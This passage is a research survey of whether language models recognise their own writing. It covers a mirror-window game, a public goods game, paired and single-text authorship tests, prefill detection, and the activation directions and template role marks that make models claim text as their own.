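A model can wait and choose the source that sounds more like it, but the game's designers hoped to see more deliberate strategies. One is marking, in which the model writes something so odd that only a player trying to stand out would choose it. Another is message passing, in which the model spreads a message over successive turns, such as "I'm", "the" and "mirror". Both strategies require the model to foresee that it will soon see two lists without knowing which is its own.

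Claude Opus 4.6, using written reasoning, was the best player. The designers made the window progressively harder to tell from the mirror:

| What the window showed | Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Words that various models had chosen outside the game | Nearly always right |
| Words that Opus had chosen outside the game | Still did very well |
| Words from Opus's earlier games, in random order | Still did well |
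| Words from a live model continuing the pattern | Still did well |
| The same, but the prompt said that the live model was a copy of Opus | Chance |
| Words from a live model that first copied Opus's own words for one to three turns | Chance |
| Words from a second Opus playing the same game | Chance |

Opus mostly won by recognising its own style. In one game, its own words included "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Iridescent", while the window showed "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet". Opus reasoned that the longer, more ornate words sounded like its own and guessed correctly. When the window used words from its earlier games, Opus noticed that its own list was more coherent than the shuffled one. It did badly in this condition without reasoning.

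GPT-5.4 was much better at leaving marks but much worse at using them to recognise itself. It wrote rare words, symbols or invented words in more than 70% of its games, but scored at chance whether or not it had done so. In one game it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the window showed "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". It wrongly chose the window, reasoning that if someone asked it for a word without guidance, it would probably say something like "Nebula" or "Aurora". Opus lost a game in a similar way. It wrote "Quizzaciously" to make itself identifiable, then decided that "Petrichor" was more its style.

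Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly. Opus used unusual markers in fewer than 10% of its games, and the markers did not reliably improve its accuracy. The designers read hundreds of games and found no model that tried message passing.

These mistakes suggest that the models relied on what they usually write instead of considering what a player in this game would write. The result with the supposed copy fits this explanation. Telling Opus that the other source was a copy of itself makes style a poor clue, but an odd marker would still have worked. Knowing one's usual style is a kind of self-knowledge, but an outsider could also learn a model's style by reading enough of its output. Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise longer, finished texts in this way.

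The failure against a second copy of Opus that is also playing is much less informative. Both copies could leave marks, and neither could identify which mark was its own. A successful marking strategy would not demonstrate privileged access either, because any observer who knew the rules could spot the player leaving odd words. It would show that the model can plan for a time when it will lack information it has now, an ability the screenshot test does not require.

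### Playing against a namesake

Some experiments tell a model who it is dealing with and measure how its behaviour changes. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. Two models play for 20 rounds. In each round, both receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each model gains:

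(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

Here C is the model's own contribution and T is the total from both. If both contribute everything, each gets 16 points, compared with 10 if both contribute nothing. But a model gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its points, whatever the other does.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, it falsely gave the opponent the model's own name, so GPT-4o was told that it was playing GPT-4o. Some prompts also instructed the models to prioritise the common good, others to prioritise their own score, and the rest included neither instruction.

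In the first study, the prompts included a reminder every round of who the models were playing and a request for their reasoning. The second study used reworded prompts without the reminders or the request. The table shows how the average contribution changed when the prompt used the model's own name, in games where both models had the same instruction.

| Model | Common good, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Own score, study 1 | Own score, study 2 |
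|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

The name clearly affected play in the first study, but the effect was smaller in the second and sometimes reversed. Long and Teplica suspected that the constant reminders had made the models wary. One of Sonnet 4's reasoning traces included a complaint that this was the seventh reminder.

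None of this required a model to recognise itself. For three of the four models in the first study, a gap of two to three points was already present in the first round, before they had seen any play. The gap must have come from what the prompt told them about their opponent, which was false.

The models may not even have been responding to the idea of playing themselves. They were told that their opponent was either an anonymous agent or a model with their own name, never a model with a different name. Sonnet 4, told that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4", once reasoned only that its opponent must be another AI.

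In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played each other, both when the prompt gave their name and when it didn't. When told to prioritise the common good, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if the prompt gave the name. Since it was playing copies of itself in both conditions, the difference again came from the prompt. To test recognition, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same, change the opponent, and let the models see more of each other than point totals.

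## Can a language model pick out the text it wrote?

A finished text gives a model much more information than point totals do. Researchers have therefore had models write summaries, answers or stories, then asked them in a new conversation to pick out their own texts from those written by others. The model has no record of having written them, so it can judge only from the words.

### Choosing between two texts, or judging one

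In the paired format, the model sees one text it wrote and one by a person or another model, and picks its own. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Many models favour one position, either first or second, so researchers usually ask twice with the order swapped.

In the single-text format, the model answers yes or no to whether it wrote a given text. The accuracy it can reach without recognising its own writing depends on the mix of texts. If half of them are its own, guessing gives 50%. If only one in ten is, always answering "no" gives 90%. With that second mix, a model that says "yes" to 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others scores only 80%, even though it clearly has some ability to recognise its writing. Because accuracy alone can mislead, researchers also need to compare how often a model says "yes" to its own texts with how often it says "yes" to other texts.

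*AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023), an early study that used single texts, found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard could tell their own writing from a person's, while Claude could not. But ChatGPT also detected some of Claude's text as AI-generated, so it was at least partly recognising AI writing in general.

### The disagreement of 2024

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the models tend to give high marks to their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether they do this because they recognise it as their own. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets that included human summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarise the same articles.

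GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy when the alternatives came from the other two models and from people. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of either GPT model. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to a useful degree, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it was.

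The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the right answer given. Accuracy rose above 90%, and training on one dataset also helped on the other. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference. When they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, both GPT models switched their preference to the summary that now carried their own name, though only on one of the two datasets. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries or counting their vowels, fell on the same straight line relating recognition to preference. Panickssery and colleagues take this to mean that the fine-tuning did not create the link artificially,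 but the result would also be expected if a model used the same judgement to answer "Which did you write?" and "Which is better?".

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition. They adapted the security questions a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions meant to help it tell its own answers from those of other models. Some asked for a character with three unusual powers, and others for a count of the letter "e" in a sentence. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed any answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model saw a question with two, three or five answers and tried to pick the one it had written. Each model made more than 45,000 of these choices.

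When choosing between two answers, some models scored above the roughly 50% expected by chance, but others scored well below it. A model that scores 37% must be detecting a real difference between the answers but choosing the wrong one. Davidson and colleagues found that most models ranked the answers in a similar order, which roughly matched the public leaderboard rankings of the models that wrote them, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Weaker models picked stronger models' answers, while stronger models picked their own. The models also did no better on questions they had written themselves, so they had not managed to predict which questions would make their own answers recognizable.

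When models did pick out their own text, it was often because of verbal habits. Llama 3 70B tended to open with a compliment or enthusiasm, and Claude 3 Opus often began by explaining that an AI couldn't really do what the question asked. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models when the researchers limited answers to 100 words.

| Model | Neither habit | With an opening flourish | With a refusal |
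|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Command R+ | 37% | 36% | 39% |

Llama 3 70B and Opus stayed above 60% even on answers with neither habit. This could be weak self-recognition, or the two models may have written answers that most models, including themselves, tend to choose.

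### When the better text happens to be one's own

Suppose a model always picks the better of two texts, and its own text is better in 65 of 100 pairs. It scores 65% without recognising its own writing. A second model that does recognise its writing, but imperfectly, could also score 65%, regardless of which text is better. Splitting the pairs by quality distinguishes the two models, because the first scores 100% when its own text is better and 0% when it is worse, while the second scores 65% in both groups.

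| Strategy | Right when own text is better (65 pairs) | Right when own text is worse (35 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better text | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Recognises its own text | About 42 | About 23 | 65 |

This check requires an independent measure of quality, such as ratings from people. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked this control.

Davidson and colleagues' method of comparing scores has the same weakness. They assume that a model gives every answer a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers centre on zero, and scores for its own answers centre on X. On pairs, this gives:

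accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into the probability that the model's own answer wins. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to an X of about 0.54. The researchers introduce X as the model's capacity to recognise itself, but anything that makes its own answers more attractive, including better quality, also raises X.

A cheaper control than human ratings is to show the model the same pairs and ask which text it prefers. When Davidson and colleagues did this, individual scores shifted but the overall pattern stayed much the same, which suggests that the models were largely making the same judgement both times. The researchers also paired answers to unrelated questions and hid the questions. This makes it hard to judge which answer is better, but a distinctive style should still be recognisable. Many models' scores moved towards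 50%, which also suggests that they had been choosing by quality.

Researchers can also compare two models on the same pairs of texts. If both pick the better text, and one picks its own 65% of the time, the other must pick its own 35% of the time, for a total of 100%. A larger total means that each model favours its own text. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100% when they asked models which summary was better. Shared standards of quality cannot produce that result, but a model may prefer the sort of summary it writes without recognizing it as its own.

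### Length, and the effect of post-training

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that a small Llama 3 assistant was using length to pick out its own writing. It did surprisingly well on four collections of texts, but its own texts were often longer than the alternatives. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the assistant lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other AI assistants, though it could still tell its writing from a person's.

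This explains part of the disagreement. Developers put their assistants through similar post-training, so the assistants write similarly. A model can therefore tell its own text from a human's much more easily than from another assistant's. The comparison with human text is also a weaker test of self-recognition, because a model can pass by knowing that it is an AI and choosing the text that sounds AI-written.

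Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the assistant one text at a time. They counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability after one of its own texts than after a human one. Chance on this measure is 50%, regardless of how often the model says "yes" overall. The assistant scored between 52% and 66% on the four collections, and only the lowest score was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The base model, which had no post-training, stayed within two points of 50% when tested on its own texts. The researchers conclude that the assistant probably learned its own style during post-training. The assistant's answers were only weakly related to how predictable each text was to it, although predictability would have been a useful clue.

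In the paired format, the base model also used length to tell the texts apart, but it attributed the longer ones to someone else when they were its own. The assistant correctly attributed the longer texts to itself. Length may therefore be more than a confound, because knowing that one tends to write at length is a small piece of self-knowledge.

### Knowing which author you are

Rudolf Laine and colleagues separated these two steps in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the dataset's self-recognition task. The model continues a short piece of human writing, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original one. They then show the model a pair labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one version, it must say which entity it is. In the other, it gets a second pair and must work out which entity wrote which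 text. Chance is 50% in both versions.

The second version requires only matching styles across the two pairs, which someone who wrote none of the texts could do. The first requires the model to connect one of the styles with itself. But since the other author is always human, the model may again need to know only that it is an AI.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Laine's results as mixed across models but clearly above chance for some. Li and colleagues ran the task on 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as one of 15 tests of different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 out of 100 on all 15, so it beat chance at recognising its own writing, though not necessarily by much. All 18 models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

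### Ten models judge each other's texts

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by leaving out human texts. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for stories, opinion essays and technical explanations. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time.

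When the models were asked whether they had written each text, they averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. No model beat the 90% it would have scored by always answering "no", since only one text in ten was its own.

Falling below 90% does not prove that a model can't recognise itself, as the earlier example of a model with 80% accuracy shows. Bai and colleagues therefore also report F1, a score that combines precision (P), the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall (R), the share of its own texts that it claims:

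F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model in that example would get an F1 of 44%, while one that claimed to have written every text would get 18%. All ten models in the study scored below 30%, so any recognition was weak.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek claimed almost none of the texts, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them and Gemini claimed most of the long ones. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 answered "no" because it seemed unwise to claim authorship without being certain. Such a model may partly recognise its own text and still not claim it, much as an animal may see a mark on its face and not touch it. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves. The paired format prevents a model from rejecting every text, because it has to choose one.

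The researchers also asked each model to name the author from a list of all ten. Between 10% and 11% of the answers were correct at either length, about what guessing would produce. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although these families had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models named themselves at least once on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it would have identified all of its own texts correctly even without recognizing them.

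The reasoning traces suggest that reputation played a large part. The models often described GPT and Claude, and sometimes Gemini, as the top tier, and attributed good writing to them. Davidson and colleagues found something similar, but here the models linked quality to famous names as well as to themselves. GPT-5 once cited the phrase "not merely X but Y" as typical of Claude, but Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

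Naming the author also requires a model to know which models exist and which one it is. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option because it believed OpenAI had not released such a model. When the researchers asked GLM who it was, it said Claude half the time. These mistakes lower a model's score on the naming task whether or not it recognises its own style. The models also did poorly on the yes-or-no question, where such mistakes matter less because the question doesn't name any model.

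Bai and colleagues present their findings as contradicting Panickssery and colleagues, but the two studies tested models under very different conditions. The earlier study used pairs of texts, included human writing and didn't control for quality or length. Bai and colleagues used single texts, all written by AI assistants. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that models should do better under the earlier study's conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 has since done well at recognising its own style in the Mirror-Window Game, so the failures found in 2025 may not extend to every newer model.

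### Finding another author's edit

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, describes a closer analogue of the mark test. One model wrote a story, another altered a small part of it, and the first then had to find the altered part. The story corresponds to the reflection and the edit to the dye.

The researchers used six models and 36,000 stories. Accuracy was consistently above chance, but it varied widely with the pairing of author and editor. Sometimes one model found a second model's edits more easily than the second found the first's. Longer stories made the task harder, and so did edits near the beginning or end.

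The models may have found the edits by noticing sentences that didn't fit the text around them. That would help explain why they had more difficulty near the start and end of a story, where there is less text on one side for comparison. But a reader can notice a bad fit without knowing who wrote the rest. An editor, for example, can often spot a paragraph that someone else has inserted into an author's manuscript.

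Two comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. In the first, a counterpart to the sham mark, the author model edits its own story. If it finds its own edits as easily as another model's, it is probably reacting to disruption in the story rather than to a foreign style. In the second, a model that wrote neither the original nor the edits looks for the edits in the same stories. If it does as well as the author model, the author has no special advantage.

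### A learned style and one's own

Even perfect accuracy on these tests would not show how the model knew. Suppose that a model's training data includes many pages labelled as ChatGPT's writing, and that post-training teaches the model that it is ChatGPT. When it sees two texts, it can recognise ChatGPT's style, recall that it is ChatGPT and choose correctly. Another model trained on the same pages could pick out the same text, and would differ only in saying "ChatGPT wrote this" instead of "I wrote this". A model that has wrongly learned to call itself Claude, as GLM sometimes does, might recognise Claude's style perfectly and claim Claude's texts as its own.

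Davidson and colleagues doubt that labelled text on the internet can explain how recent models behave. Post-training is a more likely explanation, since it often involves showing a model several of its own outputs and rewarding the better ones. A model could learn to recognize its own writing habits this way, as people learn what their voice sounds like from recordings. A model that identifies its own texts by style meets the definition of self-recognition. But an outsider could learn the same style, as in the Mirror-Window Game, so the ability doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

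Panickssery and colleagues achieved over 90% accuracy by fine-tuning, but this doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge either. They told the models during training which summaries the models had written, and the same examples could presumably teach a different model to pick out GPT-3.5's summaries. A better test would give an outsider many samples of a model's writing, then compare how well the outsider and the model identify the model's writing among new texts of equal length and quality. If the model still did better, it would be using something about itself that the samples did not contain.

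## What inside a model marks text as its own?

Researchers have studied how a model might recognise its own text by looking inside open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks for anyone to run and inspect. A model could use two cues, whether the text matches what it would have written and whether the chat template labels the text as the assistant's. In ordinary conversations the cues agree, because the assistant's turn contains what the model wrote. Researchers can separate them by placing another author's text in the assistant's turn, or the model's own text somewhere else.

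A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer, or stage of processing. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that appears in two of these studies, has 80 layers. Researchers can measure how strongly the activations follow a direction, which is a fixed pattern across those numbers. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting the pattern while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Steering matters because a model may carry information that it never uses.

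### More confident on its own words

Suppose a model is choosing between four possible next words. If it gives one word a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy of its prediction is about 0.24 bits. If it gives each word 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. Entropy is the same whichever word comes next, while surprise depends on that word and equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the first case, the surprise is about 0.04 bits if the 97% word comes next and about 6.6 bits if one of the 1% words does.

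In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model predicts more confidently when the text so far is its own. They had five assistants from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. They then had each model read all the replies, placed in the assistant's turn, and averaged its entropy over the tokens; lower entropy means more confident predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. Even Llama and Qwen, whose answers sounded similar, were each more confident when continuing their own.

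The exchange of replies rules out the explanation that Llama just wrote more predictable prose than the others. In that case, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's replies.

The researchers also had Llama read the replies either in the user's turn or without any template. It was still more confident on its own text, though the gap was largest in the assistant's turn, so both the source of the text and its label lowered entropy. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

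This result doesn't appear before post-training, though one might expect it from any model, since a model's own replies consist of words to which it assigned high probability. G. and Lindsey used versions of OLMo 3 32B that Ai2, a research institute, has released from several stages of training. They compared each version's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by other models.

| Version of OLMo 3 | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without a template |
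|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| After learning from example replies | More confident on its own text | Less confident on its own text |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse replies | More confident on its own text | More confident on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Wider gap | Wider gap |

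In the first two stages of post-training, the model learned from existing replies rather than ones it had just produced. This effect therefore does not require the model to practice on its own output, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still.

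To test the link between surprise and confidence, they held a text fixed, added one more word from somewhere in the model's ranking of likely words, and recorded how its entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the new word, ΔH is the change in entropy, and S is the word's surprise. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, so S − H is the surprise beyond what the model should expect. The slope a was similar everywhere, with the model becoming less confident after unusually surprising words and more confident after unusually predictable ones. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of an assistant's reply, where the model grew more confident even after a word exactly as surprising as expected.

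Steering Llama's activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of its predictions, and steering them towards low surprise lowered it. This entropy can also be read from Llama's activations, but steering along the direction that encodes it changed almost nothing.

The model's response depends not only on who wrote the words but also on whether they fit what it was about to write. When asked to "think of a food", Llama tends to settle on a topic before its first word. The researchers took an opening that Llama had written in answer to "Describe haggis" and placed it after the request to think of a food. Llama's entropy was higher than when the same opening followed the haggis request. The food request also allows a wider range of answers, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the base model showed the opposite pattern.

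### Reporting a prefill

Llama can also report a prefill when asked. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to finish the answer and then give a verdict. On five topics where it reliably detected the prefill, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 56% and 99%.

A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and reuses them later. After Llama had answered, the researchers replaced its stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The reply stayed the same, but the probability that Llama would call it "prefilled" fell below 1% on four of the five topics and to 16% on the other. When Llama had chosen its topic freely, the same kind of swap made it wrongly report a prefill on all eight topics tested, though not always at the same point in the reply.

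The researchers then split the swap's effect into the part that lay along the entropy and surprise directions and the part that did not. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore seems to become less confident after foreign words through one mechanism and to report a prefill through another that operates only when it has to give a verdict.

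In one transcript, Llama's explanation for a correct verdict was that a phrase was more poetic than its usual tone. The researchers could reverse such verdicts without changing the reply, so these explanations may be confabulations. The correct verdicts don't demonstrate privileged access either, because the swap replaced Llama's whole reading of the question, not just its intention. Even someone without access to Llama's intentions would be suspicious of an answer about apples if they thought the question was "Describe haggis."

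The separation may explain why Llama 3 8B made so little use of predictability when Ackerman and Panickssery asked it which texts it had written. A model can evidently react to its own text without using that reaction in its answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in newer models. When a prefill didn't match a model's style, this mainly affected whether the model flagged it, while a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

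### The label on the message

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the second cue. They prepared 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you", such as a list of entries on a ledger page. They placed the same texts in assistant, user or system messages, so only the template's treatment of the message could make a difference.

This tests assigned role, not authorship. The models had not written the descriptions, but a model was scored as correct if it claimed one that appeared in the assistant's turn. Li and colleagues defend this choice because the context is a deployed model's only record of what it wrote. That is true, but a model that passes would also accept any prefill as its own unless the style revealed otherwise.

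To look for an internal mark, the researchers measured the distances between the activations for the three versions of a text and calculated:

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

A small R means that the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version lies apart from them. The researchers also calculated this ratio with the user version as the odd one out, and again with the system version. They counted a layer as marked if the assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the texts, and a model as having the mark if it had a marked layer beyond the first third of its layers. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had the mark.

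The researchers then asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. Seven models recognised the assistant's message as their own. All seven had the internal mark, six others had the mark without recognising the message, and twelve had neither. If recognition and the mark were unrelated, there would be a 0.4% chance that all seven were among the 13 models with the mark. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but the seven include two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two Qwen3.8 models from Alibaba.

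A model counted as having "recognised" assistant messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for them than for other messages. With written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of assistant messages and none of the others. LG's EXAONE also qualified, with 17% for assistant messages and 5% for the others. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the mark at every layer, but without reasoning it answered "you" about 55% of the time regardless of the message's role. Models that Bai and colleagues found unwilling to claim their own writing may also have had information that their answers didn't reveal, though those texts carried no assistant label.

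### Removing and creating the mark

A correlation across 25 models can't show that the mark causes recognition, so Li and colleagues edited the mark. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. To remove the mark, they replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with the values the same text had as a user message. To add it, they did the reverse. The table, partly calculated from the effects they report, shows how often each model answered "you".

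| Model | Assistant message | After removal | User message | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 3% | 0% | 51% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 7% | 5% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

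Removal worked on every model, but installation was less reliable and barely affected GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the answers by at most 15 percentage points. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

To test whether the directions matter beyond the question "who wrote this?", the researchers set up a number game that never asks it. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses. A message announces that its writer is the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message is in the assistant's turn and guess a number if it is in the user's turn. To choose correctly, the model has to keep track of whose message it was.

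The researchers ran the game with two versions of the rules. MiMo and EXAONE failed a preliminary check because they acted as the setter almost regardless of who had made the announcement. When the edits changed the role of any other model, the change was always in the predicted direction. Under one version of the rules, removal stopped gpt-oss-120b from acting as the setter in all 100 games. Removal had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when it ran without reasoning, and installation had no effect when it ran with reasoning. The edits left the role header unchanged, so a model may still have been able to read its role from there.

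### How much of the mark is formatting?

Some templates change more than the role name. Qwen3.8's template also places an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left this block out and turned reasoning off, the mark survived in only nine of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, all of them early, and the share of assistant messages the model claimed as its own fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning on, the mark remained in most layers and the model claimed 63% of assistant messages. Hiding the extra tokens from gpt-oss weakened its claims but did not eliminate them.

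Li and colleagues reject the idea that the formatting explains the mark. They point out that two models have the mark although their templates add nothing to assistant messages, and that installing the mark in user messages, which lack the formatting, makes models claim those messages as their own. Neither argument settles whether recognition depends on the formatting. Those two models didn't recognise assistant messages, and the researchers copied the installed values from messages that had the formatting. All seven models that passed the main test use templates that add something to assistant messages.

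The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from a second version of the test, in which the text followed a user's request, as assistant messages normally do. Google's Gemma 4 31B recognised the assistant's message in this version, even though the model's template adds no extra formatting. So the role name can be enough for some models, but extra formatting probably contributes to several of the results.

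Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, while the older Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models of the same size and architecture do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops when developers train models to act as agents, which must keep their own records apart from other text. The same confound applies here, because the older models' templates lack the empty reasoning block.

### A direction for "I wrote this"

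A model cannot use the role label to recognize its own writing in a new conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery searched inside Llama 3 8B for what controls its claims of authorship in that situation. They used 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had judged correctly. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for the model's texts, then removed from the result whatever also distinguished "yes" from "no" or "I" from "she".

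Adding the resulting direction at around the sixteenth layer made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them, regardless of who the author was. The model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction barely affected its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

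Strong steering can force behaviour that a model would normally produce in some other way, so deleting the direction is a better test of whether the model uses it. Deletion reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests that the model relies partly on the direction.

The researchers also added the direction to the words of a text, but not at the point where the model answers. This could reverse the model's choice even in the paired format, where it answers "1" or "2" and never claims authorship directly. The direction seems to affect how the model reads a text as well as what it says about the text.

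Activations aligned most strongly with the direction on cheerful, conversational texts and pointed the opposite way on unpleasant or technical ones, so the direction tracks whether a text sounds like a chatbot's. The base model's activations also aligned with it more on assistant-written text, but this did not affect that model's answers. Post-training seems to have linked a style the network could already detect to the answer "me".

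### The Assistant and its characters

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) used role play to investigate who this "me" is. G. instructed Llama 3.1 70B to be one of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character summarised each of 30 news articles in one sentence. G. then showed the summaries to every character and to the ordinary Assistant, and asked each whether it had written them.

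Although the same network wrote all of these summaries, the Assistant gave "me" a probability of 89% on the librarian's and 5% on the pirate's. It also claimed summaries by the base version of Llama about as confidently as its own. The model therefore seems to recognise a voice rather than the network that produced the text.

Low entropy cannot fully explain these claims. The model predicts famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, very confidently because it has memorised them, yet it correctly denies having written them. Comparing the Assistant's entropy on a character's text with the character's own entropy explained the claims better. The more the Assistant's entropy exceeded the character's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text (correlation −0.81 across the 22 characters).

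For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the claims were best predicted by comparing the character's entropy on a text with the Assistant's entropy on the same text, whoever had written it. G. also tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the best three of the 23. A pirate that follows this rule would claim texts that suit a pirate better than they suit the Assistant. This could explain why the pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's.

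That rule is inferred from correlations, and G. did not find the circuit that would carry it out. For characters left out of the fitting, predicted and actual claims had a modest correlation of 0.47. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives independent support for treating the Assistant as special. It found that characters the model role-plays retain a core of the Assistant's internal features, whereas characters in a story the model tells do not.

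When G. steered Llama's activations along an entropy-related direction, the share of summaries the Assistant claimed as its own ranged from about 5% to 99%, regardless of who had written them. Yet prefill reports in the same model did not depend on the entropy directions, so judging a finished summary and judging the start of one's current reply may be separate abilities. The steering also worked mainly through the words before the summary, and steering only the summary made the model deny writing any of them. G. takes this to mean that several mechanisms contribute to the judgement.

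### What the mirror tests can pick up

These findings help explain how a chatbot can identify its last reply when a user pastes it back. Once it has matched the pasted text to the earlier copy, it can use the assistant's mark on that copy. A model without a usable mark could notice the repetition but attribute the text to the wrong speaker. G.'s results suggest that a model would judge by the Assistant's usual voice in the Mirror-Window Game, where the label doesn't help. That fits the games in which models left odd words as markers and then denied writing them.

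It is less clear how a model would answer if the two cues conflicted. G. and Lindsey varied both and found that each affected confidence, but a model's confidence and its stated answer do not always match. Li and colleagues used the same prepared texts for every model, so they could not test whether a model would recognise its own words in a user's message. Most of this evidence also comes from models smaller or older than the leading commercial systems, whose internal activations outsiders cannot inspect.

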